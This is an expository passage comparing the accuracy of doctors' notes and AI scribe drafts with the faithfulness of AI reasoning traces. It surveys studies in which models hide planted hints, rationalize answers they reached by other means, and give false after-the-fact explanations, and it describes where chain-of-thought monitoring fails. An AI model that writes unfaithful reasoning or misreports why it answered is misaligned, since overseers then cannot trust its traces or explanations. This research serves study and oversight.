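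Ericsson and Simon's work on verbal reports suggests caution in drawing conclusions from what a record made at the time leaves out. The gap in Daish's plan was useful evidence mainly because the judge could compare it with her habits, her colleagues' notes and the computer's timings.

### Notes that record more than happened

A log can prove that a doctor wrote a note during the visit and never changed it, but not that the doctor listened to the patient's lungs, as the note says. To find out whether prompt notes are accurate, someone has to observe visits and compare them with the notes.

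*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared doctors' notes with their observed behavior in two American emergency departments. Researchers followed 180 visits by nine licensed doctors who were still training in emergency medicine. The doctors knew they were being observed and recorded, but thought the study was about how they spent their time. Observers ticked off each part of the physical examination, and researchers listened to the recordings for questions about symptoms.

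In the typical (median) note, the doctor reported asking about symptoms in 14 body systems, such as the heart or the digestive tract, but the recordings supported only 5. Overall, the researchers confirmed 38.5% of the systems in the notes. Part of the gap came from a stock phrase that all other systems were negative, which they counted as a claim to have covered all 14. Without that phrase, they could confirm 54.2%. For the physical examination, they confirmed 53.2% of the systems where the note described something an observer could have seen.

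Berdahl and colleagues counted how often notes described an examination that no observer had seen, and found that these errors varied with the patient's reason for coming in.

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat exam not confirmed | Heart and lung exam not confirmed | Abdominal or genitourinary exam not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 (85%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
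| Digestive or genitourinary problem | 27 of 33 (82%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 3 of 55 (5%) |

So the doctors nearly always did the examination that mattered most, and the doubtful entries were mainly about other parts of the body. That is reassuring for a patient with stomach pain, but less so for anyone who later uses the note to rule out a throat problem.

The study was small, and all nine doctors came from one training programme. Three others withdrew their data after learning its real purpose. Most of the observers were undergraduates, who might have missed a quick look at a throat. Such mistakes wouldn't explain why questions were missing from the recordings, although some conversations may have taken place when no observer was there.

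Billing is a plausible cause of inaccurate notes. In 1995 the US government's health insurance agency began tying doctors' pay to what they documented, and electronic records have since made it easy to fill a note with ready-made text. Berdahl and colleagues want insurers to stop rewarding long notes. They chose two hospitals partly to see whether different billing pressures led to different levels of inaccuracy, but each doctor behaved much the same at both. Habit may matter more than local pressure, or the pressures may have been similar.

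Fear of lawsuits gives doctors another reason to write more. LSU Law's *Medical Records as a Plaintiff's Weapon* observes that patients can show a court their injuries, but doctors have only their records to prove that negligence did not cause them. Training slides from UNMC (2022), an American medical centre, warn staff that notes they write to protect themselves almost always backfire. This warning suggests that the temptation is familiar, but does not show how often doctors give in to it.

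Patients also report errors in their notes. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients at three American health systems that let them read their notes. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note, 21.1% said they had found a mistake, and 42.3% of those considered it serious.

The researchers classified 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. Twenty-four concerned the physical examination, including examinations that patients said had never taken place. Another 24 concerned conversations or other events in the notes that patients said had not happened. One patient complained that a note recorded a discussion of an injection's risks and benefits, when the doctor had only said that he had given hundreds of these injections.

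Nobody checked these reports against recordings, and patients misremember appointments too. Only 21.7% of the people invited replied. The 21.1% is a share of patients, not of notes, and people who had read four or more notes were much more likely to report a mistake than people who had read one (27% against 9.9%). We therefore can't tell from the survey how many notes are wrong. But its examples of examinations and conversations that never happened resemble what the emergency department observers found.

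Bell and colleagues note that overworked clinicians spread errors by pasting in older parts of the record. Pasted text appears under the current date, so it looks newly written even if nobody has checked it since the patient's first visit. One patient in the survey had been sober for six years, but new doctors kept reading that the patient drank socially. Another had recovered from addiction, but their history still described active drug use. Copying may not have caused either error, but it makes such errors easy to preserve.

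Some record systems now let patients comment on their records. In *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, patients pointed out errors or gaps, or disagreed with the record, in 590 of 1,655 comments (35.7%). If a comment stays beside the original note, it works much like a visible amendment by the patient. Readers can see that the two accounts differ, even if they can't tell which is right.

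### How accurate are AI scribes?

An AI scribe records an appointment and drafts the note, which the doctor then edits and signs. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes an emergency department system in which the draft arrives within minutes of the recording ending. The draft covers the patient's history, the examination, the test results and the "assessment and plan", where the doctor says what is probably wrong and what to do about it.

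A draft made this quickly should easily meet any rule about timing. It might also reduce the padding that Berdahl and colleagues found, because questions that nobody asked won't be in the recording. But the software can invent things, and it can't capture an examination done in silence. Human scribes had made little difference in the emergency departments, where the recordings confirmed 36.7% of the symptom entries when a scribe had helped and 40.1% when none had. This comparison is weak, because every visit with a scribe took place at just one of the two hospitals.

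In the randomised trial *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), 238 doctors used Nabla, used Microsoft's DAX Copilot or worked as usual. Nabla cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX Copilot made no significant difference. Doctors using either scribe reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". In another randomised trial, by Afshar and colleagues, average scores for different aspects of note quality ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5, according to a summary by Consultant360.

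*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at a Californian health system in the summer of 2024, in which doctors checked 356 AI-generated drafts of notes on their own patients. They found that 18% left out something the doctor would have included, 11.5% contained something the software had made up, and 9.3% misused something someone had really said. In 19 drafts (5.3%), an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain.

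These doctors had volunteered to try the software, and they checked the drafts from memory. They were probably more likely to spot a false diagnosis than a missing passing remark about weight loss, so the true rate of omissions may have been higher. Newer versions of the software may make fewer mistakes.

Comparisons of AI-written and human-written notes have given conflicting results. In a study led by the Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated appointments. Raters who did not know which notes were AI-written scored the human notes higher in every case, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports a gap of up to 23 points on a 50-point scale. But NEJM Clinician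 points out that some of the recordings were difficult, with accented speech, background noise or speakers in masks.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes from an outpatient clinic. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. They were more thorough and better organised but scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). With so few notes, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Still, errors may be harder to notice in a well-organised note than in a messy one.

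The doctor's review is therefore important. Across the 960 notes for which Taylor and colleagues had editing data, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Some of the untouched notes may have needed no changes, since doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, which is hard to explain by the quality of the drafts alone.

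Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined the changes 73 clinicians made to 200 AI-drafted notes. Most of the changes concerned clinical facts. Of 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved tests or procedures, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. In 4.1% of passages, the clinician changed how certain the note sounded, for example by turning "due to" into "likely due to".

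### Signing reasons that software drafted

A doctor can correct a drug dose fairly easily by comparing the draft with the prescription. Correcting an explanation of the doctor's own thinking is harder, because the doctor may never have said much of it aloud.

In a hypothetical case, a GP sees a woman with a headache. The GP considers a brain haemorrhage but silently rules it out because the pain came on slowly and she is moving normally. They talk about her stressful job, and the GP tells her she probably has a tension headache. The scribe drafts "likely tension headache, given recent stress at work". The GP reads this, finds it sensible and signs it.

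The note is prompt and the reason is medically acceptable, but stress may have played no part in the GP's decision. If so, the stated reason is a rationalization, though the GP is still responsible for it. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of using a scribe in a heart clinic, says that the clinician remains fully responsible for what is signed. Signing makes the clinician answerable for the note, as it makes an official answerable for a decision that AI has drafted, but it doesn't show whether the signer reasoned as the text states.

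Some mistakes are easy to catch, such as the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which the heart clinic's staff once found in a draft after a patient had talked about having cancer. A plausible but wrong reason is much easier to miss, because a busy doctor could accept it without remembering the real one. People in the photograph experiment by Johansson and colleagues similarly defended choices they had not made. The scribe studies have mostly measured whether notes are accurate, complete and useful, so they provide little evidence of how often doctors accept wrong reasons.

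A doctor who changes "due to" to "likely due to" has evidently thought about the sentence. But if the doctor signs it unchanged, a reader can't tell whether they agreed with it or didn't read it. The emergency department system includes a section stating that the clinician reviewed the draft. However, the stock phrase about "all other systems" also stated that doctors had done something, and the recordings often didn't support it.

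Hospitals could make the signature more informative by keeping the AI draft alongside the final note. Guo and colleagues could study the edits only because they had both versions. A reviewer could see which words came from the software and which the doctor had changed, much as an audit log shows who altered an old entry. Neither version would mention the haemorrhage that the GP silently ruled out, unless the GP mentioned it aloud during the appointment or typed it in before signing.

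## What an AI reasoning trace records, and who keeps it

Many language models now write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. A trace is an excellent contemporaneous record if judged only by its date, because it always comes before the answer and nobody has to remember to take notes. But a model, like the licensing officer, can write down one reason and answer because of something else. The people responsible for checking a model's decision often can't read the trace, because the company that built the model doesn't show it to them.

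### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose a city uses a model to decide the food cart application. Call the application and the city's instructions *x*. The model first samples a trace, *c*, which might discuss the pitch, the hydrant and the fire rule. It then samples an answer, *a*, such as "refuse". The probability of getting that trace and that answer is

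*P*(*c*, *a* | *x*) = *P*(*c* | *x*) × *P*(*a* | *x*, *c*)

The last term includes *x* as well as *c*, so the answer can depend directly on the application, whatever the trace contains. For example, the applicant's surname can make a refusal more likely even if the trace, written before the answer, is only about the hydrant. In the extreme case, *P*(*a* | *x*, *c*) is the same for every possible trace, and the trace has no effect on the answer.

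The surname could also affect the trace, by making the model more likely to mention the hydrant for some applicants than for others. The hydrant argument would then be a real cause of the refusal, but the trace would not show why the model made it.

The model also does much calculation that it never writes down. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a model calculating the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. The trace wrongly gives the third side as 16, but a later step adds 13, the correct length, without mentioning a correction. Following the written steps would give 33 instead of 30, so the model must have found the right length some other way. Researchers say such a trace lacks faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasoning matches what caused the answer.

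Researchers can measure how much a written step changes the likely answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped a model's reasoning on maths problems after each step, had it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one trace, a step that raised the possibility of an error in the problem setup made no difference. A later step looked much like it but raised the possibility of an error in the coordinates of point A, and it increased the share of runs that reached the original answer from about 52% to about 94%.

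The same method shows how early the result becomes predictable. For one small model, the correct answer was more likely than not at every step in 61% of responses written in "thinking" mode, compared with 24% when that mode was off. Du and colleagues conclude that in thinking mode the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write, much as an officer might decide at first glance and write the note afterwards. But the model wrote new reasoning in each of the 50 attempts, so a model that reliably worked out the answer as it wrote would score just as highly. The trace may still have been necessary to reach the answer, even though the outcome was predictable.

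Training also affects what goes into a trace. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program checks its final answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make traces like those that led to correct answers more likely. This encourages the model to write down intermediate results it needs, such as the stages of a long multiplication. But a reward that depends only on the answer doesn't encourage the model to mention an influence like the surname. A trace is therefore closer to rough working than to a statement of reasons. Du and colleagues cite a similar argument, that a trace may best be seen as part of the model's computation rather than as a message to a reader.

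### Four records of one decision

If the applicant appeals, the city might offer any of four records as "the AI's reasoning".

| Record | When and how it comes about | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | The model writes it before the answer | What the model had written before it answered |
| Trace summary | A model condenses the raw trace, often while the first model is still writing | Roughly what the trace covered, if the summary is accurate |
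| After-the-fact explanation | A model writes it when someone asks, after the answer | What the model gives as a reason when asked |
| Provenance record | Software logs inputs, permissions, tool calls and outputs as they occur | What the model received and did, and when |

None of these alone proves why the model refused the licence. David Hoffman's *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* explains the gap with a contract dispute. Software agents for a buyer and a supplier agree a deal overnight. Months later the two companies disagree about an ambiguous term, and a lawyer wants to know what each agent took it to mean.

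Hoffman, who teaches contract law, says "a log of the agent's reasoning" could mean two things. A provenance record shows what instructions the agent had, what it was allowed to do, which tools it used and what it agreed to, with times and digital signatures. A fidelity record would be a trustworthy account of why it agreed. Hoffman thinks provenance is well on the way to being a solved problem, but doubts that fidelity records exist for most of today's models.

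A dated copy of the raw trace proves that the model produced those words before its answer. Showing that the words explain the decision would require separate evidence that the trace is faithful.

A provenance record can still help explain why a model made a decision. If the log shows that the model never received a map of the street, the refusal can't have rested on a distance measured from that map. If the log contains the full application and identifies the exact version of the model, an investigator can rerun the case with a different surname and see whether refusals become less common. Nisbett and Wilson tested people in much the same way.

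### Asking the model afterwards

The city could also ask the model a month later why it refused the application. The model would answer by sampling new text, starting from the application, the refusal, the city's question and perhaps the old trace.

Deciding the application did not change the model, so it has no stored memory of the decision. In principle it might still report something accurate about how it answered, because rereading the conversation makes it repeat many of the same internal calculations. But it was also trained on many explanations of refused licences, and it can write a convincing one from those alone.

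Whether a model can see its old trace depends on the product. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* explains that the company's system ignores reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation unless the model used a tool, such as a web search. OpenAI includes earlier reasoning by default in its GPT-5.6 models but did not in models released before them. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, the company's recent models also keep earlier reasoning in context.

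A model that can see its trace is like an officer rereading old notes. Its explanation should then be more consistent with the trace, but an outsider who read the same trace could do as well. If the city has changed models since the refusal, the new model may be unable to read the old trace. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, can't read reasoning produced by Claude Fable 5.2. The explanation would then come from a model that didn't make the decision and couldn't read the reasoning behind it.

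An experiment by Lindsey and others, described by Barez and colleagues, gives direct evidence that such explanations can be wrong. The researchers traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined an ordinary calculation with a kind of lookup, which matched "something near 36 plus something near 60" to an approximate total. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup.

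Like the shoppers in the stocking study, the model gave the explanation anyone would expect. The experiment tested an older, small model on a simple sum, so it shows only that a fluent report can be false, not how often newer models misreport their reasons for harder decisions.

Hoffman summarises the wider research on introspection as showing that models can report their internal states, but that this ability is limited, unreliable and dependent on context. So an after-the-fact explanation is not necessarily an invention. A model's explanation should be tested using the same comparison with outsiders that Morris and colleagues used for people. If a second model could explain the decision equally well after reading only the application and the refusal, the first model's explanation would not be evidence of introspection.

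In Hoffman's words, someone who asks an agent why it agreed to a deal gets "a fresh sentence, composed in the asking", and may get a different one the next day. Repeating the question is therefore an easy but limited check. Contradictory answers show that at least one is wrong, but a model could also give the same false explanation every time, as Claude might if it always said that it adds by carrying the one.

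Hoffman extends these doubts to saved traces and sees little in them that would obviously help a court. That seems too pessimistic, because an investigator would want to see a trace that discussed the applicant's surname before the refusal, even though a trace that didn't mention the surname would prove very little.

### Who gets to read the trace

The city would probably be a deployer, an organisation that uses another company's model to provide a service. Most deployers send their requests over the internet to the developer's computers, so the developer decides how much of the trace to send back. The main American developers return no readable reasoning by default, according to Google's *Gemini thinking* and the guides from Anthropic and OpenAI. Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek does return it, and so does Moonshot AI, according to its *use thinking models*.

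| Developer and models | Readable reasoning sent by default | Available on request |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | None | Summary |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | None | Summary |
| Google: Gemini 3 series | None | Summary |
| Moonshot AI: Kimi K3.1 Pro | The model's reasoning | Already included |
| DeepSeek: V4 models | The model's reasoning | Already included |

xAI's *Model Capabilities* states that the company encrypts the reasoning of its Grok models. The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building software agents, adds that current Grok models return only a summary in readable form.

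Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models that followed return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). AWS's *Extended thinking* told customers who wanted the full text from Claude 4 to contact their account team, so a large customer may once have been able to negotiate access. Anthropic now states that no display setting returns the raw trace.

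Developers have commercial reasons to withhold traces. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. OpenAI limits the reuse of reasoning between models and customers partly to guard against distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs. These concerns are understandable, but withholding traces leaves the deployer answerable for decisions whose recorded reasoning it can't read.

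### What a summary leaves out

A summary is a poor substitute for the original reasoning trace if the details matter. At Anthropic, the summary is written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning. The summarising model might drop the one sentence about the surname because the other forty were about the hydrant. Researchers running clinical trials are expected to keep the original record or a reliable copy, and a summary doesn't count as either.

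The deployer can at least see how much is missing, because developers charge for the full trace and report its length. OpenAI's models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one request. If the city's bill shows 20,000 reasoning tokens and the summary is a single paragraph, an auditor knows that the summary omits most of the trace. When the model did little reasoning, Google may return only an encrypted record, even if the deployer asked for a summary.

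Some of the text may be progress updates rather than summarised reasoning. Several recent Claude models can write these updates between uses of a tool, explaining what they have just found and what they will do next. Anthropic describes them as notes for the person watching, separate from the model's reasoning. But when a deployer asks for summaries, the updates arrive in the same format as the summarised reasoning, and the deployer can't tell them apart. A reviewer could therefore read a message meant for an audience as the model's private reasoning.

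### Keeping a trace that nobody can open

Deployers of the closed models can often store the full trace in encrypted form. Anthropic attaches an encrypted copy to each block of reasoning, and the deployer can keep this copy but can't read it. When the deployer sends it back with the next message, Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can continue from where it stopped.

OpenAI supplies a similar encrypted copy when a customer chooses not to have OpenAI store its responses, or has an agreement that OpenAI will retain no data. The customer may then hold a trace it can't read, while OpenAI, which could decrypt the trace, has agreed not to keep a copy.

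Both companies also check that some encrypted traces still belong to the conversation that produced them. If someone rewrites an earlier message and sends everything back to GPT-6.2, OpenAI removes the reasoning that followed the altered text. Anthropic's newest models run a similar check and may reject the whole request. The checks exist to control what the model reads next, but they also make it harder to pass off a real trace as part of a doctored conversation. An auditor would still need the developer's help to learn what the trace contained.

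Suppose the city used Claude Opus 5.5 on its default settings. When the appeal arrives, the city can produce the application, the refusal, its own log of the times and a block of encrypted text. If it asks the model for its reasons, it will get an explanation written afterwards, and several Claude models may refuse to set out their internal reasoning in an answer. Turning on summaries would help only with later applications.

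A deployer that needs the original reasoning trace can use a model whose developer returns it, or run a downloadable model on its own computers and save it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss models give full access to their reasoning, according to a user in the developer forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*. The city must choose one of these options before the first refusal, and may have to accept a less capable model.

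## Experiments on whether the trace shows what caused the answer

Suppose the city did choose a model that returns its raw trace, and can show that the model wrote about the hydrant before refusing the licence. The applicant suspects her surname was the real cause. Rerunning the application without the surname might settle this, whereas reading the trace more closely won't. In many experiments on faithfulness, researchers likewise change something that might affect the answer, measure the effect, and check whether the trace mentions it.

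The results vary widely by task. Traces are most informative about steps a model has to work through in writing, and least informative about background influences such as a patient's sex.

### Measuring an influence

The basic measure of an effect is how much the probability of an answer changes when researchers remove a factor from the prompt. Suppose the model refuses the licence in 50% of runs that include the surname and 40% of runs that don't. The surname then has an effect of 10 percentage points.

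Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, convert this into the smallest share of answers that the factor must have influenced:

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the answer with the factor and *p*₀ the probability without it. Epidemiologists call *R* the excess fraction. For the surname, *R* is (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50, or 0.20, so the surname influenced at least 20% of the refusals. If the traces give the surname as a reason in only 2% of refusals, they reveal its influence in at most a tenth of the refusals it affected.

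The 20% is a minimum because the surname may also have contributed to refusals that would have happened anyway. Like Heron and Lie's estimate of manipulated option grants, it describes a group and can't identify individual cases, so the applicant couldn't learn from it whether her surname affected her own refusal.

### Planted hints

In early experiments, researchers planted a clue in the prompt and checked whether the trace mentioned it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, which cut their accuracy by as much as 36%. The traces gave reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the ordering, much as the shoppers in the stocking study never mentioned the stockings'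 position.

Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer models trained to reason at length. They added a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and checked whether models that used the hint acknowledged it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

A trace can contain a false argument as well as an omission. In an example from Lindsey and others, the prompt posed a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but analysis of its internal calculations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 to produce that answer.

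These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Chen's figure, with different questions, hints and grading. In the same study, a keyword search found the hint in 95.5% of that model's relevant traces. A keyword search probably also counts traces that mention a hint but contain no statement that the model relied on it.

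The keyword search is still useful for comparing a model's trace with the answer it shows to users.

| Model | Hint appears in trace | Hint appears in visible answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap: models acknowledged the hint in 87.8% of traces but only 32.8% of answers. If the city used a model that returned only the answer, the city would miss most of these acknowledgments. A summary of the trace would help only if the summarising model included them.

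Hint tests let researchers know what caused the answer to change. But few real prompts contain a stray line giving the answer, and a model may not need written reasoning to copy it. Barez and colleagues cite a warning from Zaman and Srivastava that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A high score also gives little information about influences that nobody thought to plant.

### The same question backwards

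Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalization without planting anything in the prompts. They asked models pairs of ordinary factual questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and said no in 198 of 200 runs. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it also said no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each trace sounds reasonable on its own, but the model dropped its hemisphere argument when that argument would have led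 to a yes.

A model can contradict itself by chance, so the researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. And that leaning had to point to the wrong answer on the question it did worse on.

GPT-4o-mini gave unfaithful responses to 13.49% of 4,834 pairs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku to 7.42%. Models that reasoned at length had much lower rates: 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a much larger budget slightly raised its rate, because it sometimes invented reasons to answer questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

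The version of Claude that did best here acknowledged only a quarter of Chen's hints. The two tests detect different failures. Reversing a question can reveal a leaning towards yes or no, but a model that always favoured the same wrong film would pass, because its two answers would be consistent.

Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that changing the wording may make the model recall different facts, which then actually lead to different answers. They think this is unlikely to explain all the results, because the models changed facts in a systematic direction and they could partly predict the bias from a model's internal state before it began to reason. When they collected more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, about 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria. The rest may have been partly due to chance.

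### Editing the trace

Researchers can also alter the trace instead of the question and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut short a model's traces, which were about four sentences long, and asked for an answer immediately. The full trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

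The researchers also planted mistakes in the trace. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is that 7.2% of the people own at least four. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose a wrong answer.

Two other edits tested whether the trace helped the model in ways a reader couldn't see. Replacing the trace with rows of dots gave the model as much text to process but didn't improve its accuracy. Rewording the trace made little difference, so the model probably wasn't relying on a code hidden in the phrasing. These results come from a model more than three years old, and newer models may behave differently.

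Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used a similar method to study the effect of difficulty. They took questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly, planted an error in one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue.

| Type of question | Usual accuracy | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
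| Exam questions on many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu also swapped the types of error, because the maths errors had been altered numbers or operations while those in the other two sets had been false statements. False statements caused wrong answers in 6.5% of runs on grade-school maths, and altered numbers caused them in 64.5% of runs on harder arithmetic. Difficulty therefore seems to matter much more than the type of error.

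Du and colleagues found the same pattern without planting errors. Traces for hard competition problems almost always contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, while traces for easier problems often had none. AI judges that read the traces could not reliably pick out these steps, especially when the final answer was correct. A city official looking for the decisive step in a long trace may have the same difficulty.

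Jia and Mu see a dilemma in monitoring a model by reading its trace. On easy tasks the model may ignore what it wrote, and on hard ones it may follow a wrong step before anyone can intervene. The second problem matters less to someone reviewing a decision afterwards, because the wrong step and its consequences are both in the text.

Planting errors is also a strange way to test honesty. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* compares it to taking control of someone's voice to say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then letting them finish a sentence about the language of Paris. If they say "French", they contradict the words forced on them but tell the truth. A model that ignores a planted error in easy arithmetic is also behaving well, and the test doesn't show that its unedited traces are misleading.

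A trace may help a model reach the right answer without being a valid argument for it. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on artificial maths problems, for which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. In more than half of those traces, the arithmetic and syntax were correct, but the model had calculated a quantity from the wrong inputs.

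The researchers then trained another model on traces in which they had shuffled a tenth of the tokens in each affected sentence. It answered about as accurately as the original model but never produced a valid trace. The experiment does not measure faithfulness, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones.

### Looking inside the model

As a model processes each token, it calculates internal numbers called activations. Researchers can change these without changing any of the words, which avoids adding a visible error to the text the model reads.

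In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used puzzles about made-up names. One prompt might ask for the neighbour of Dova's teacher. The model writes that the teacher is Grunkum, then answers that Grunkum's neighbour is Pell. In a second version of the prompt, the teacher is Tasmo, and both versions give Tasmo's neighbour as Wick. The researchers copy the model's activations from where the second trace names Tasmo to where the first trace names Grunkum, leaving the written text unchanged. If the model now answers "Wick", the internal content of that step must have affected the answer.

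In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of the stated steps passed this test. Copying the same activations to a random place produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time. Changing the activations for the original fact in the prompt instead produced it 83% of the time, so 76.9% is close to the most the method could have detected.

Replacing "Grunkum" with "Tasmo" in the text gave a higher figure, 88.2%. The gap was about 20 percentage points on the shortest puzzles and 7 on the longest. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its stated steps, especially on easy problems. A model can reread an edited name and follow it, even if it would not normally use that step. But copying activations may also miss some of a step's influence, so the true figure could lie between the two.

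A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied less on its stated steps, and the share fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step ones. Jia and Mu found the opposite, so a harder task doesn't always make the trace more influential. All of these puzzles required the model to look up facts and write each step in a fixed format, which is much simpler than weighing a licence application.

Researchers can also try to read a model's answer from its activations before the answer appears in the trace. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained a small program called a probe to do this for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the probe's predictions with those of a second language model that read only the trace so far.

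On a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe could often predict the answer from the start, long before the reader of the trace could. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved together. Boppana and colleagues scored the mismatch between their rates of improvement. DeepSeek-R1's score was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS's scores were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227.

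So a model may write several paragraphs of apparent deliberation after it has, in effect, settled on an answer. But the deliberation is sometimes real. When a trace contained a change of mind or a sudden realisation, the probe's predictions usually also shifted a lot at some point in that response.

A probe can show that information about the answer is present early, but not that the model is already committed to it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to use a tool, such as a search engine. With a probe, they could sometimes read the decision before the model had written any reasoning. They went further by pushing the activations towards the opposite choice, which reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The model then often justified the new choice in its trace, as people in the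 photograph experiment justified choosing a face they had rejected.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, measured how a model's internal concepts affect its answer, using the same measure of effect as for prompts. They identified patterns of activation that were present both when a model answered directly and when it answered after writing a trace. They then removed these patterns and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Some of the concepts that mattered most to the answer never appeared in the written trace.

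### Is an incomplete trace misleading?

Barez and colleagues take these results as evidence that a trace is not an explanation. They think a faithful explanation must contain steps that matter, reach a conclusion that depends on them, and leave out no critical cause. They usually also require the reasoning to be sound. A trace can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The researchers examined 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces and found that 217 relied on the traces to show how a model works or that it is safe.

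The essay defending traces replies that researchers are asking models to do something people can't do either. A person's decision can depend on more factors than anyone could write down, and leaving some out isn't deceit. The essay also argues that the tests mostly show whether the answer depends on anything besides the text. If a question is easy for a model, its trace may accurately describe how it got the answer, even though it would have given the same answer without writing anything.

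Some evidence supports this more favourable view. Boppana and colleagues cite a finding by Mayne and others that models' explanations help to predict their behaviour.

The two sides partly agree. Barez and colleagues don't expect a trace to include every internal calculation, and they want people to keep reading traces for monitoring. The essay accepts that traces leave things out and are sometimes false. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a reader should trust an untested trace.

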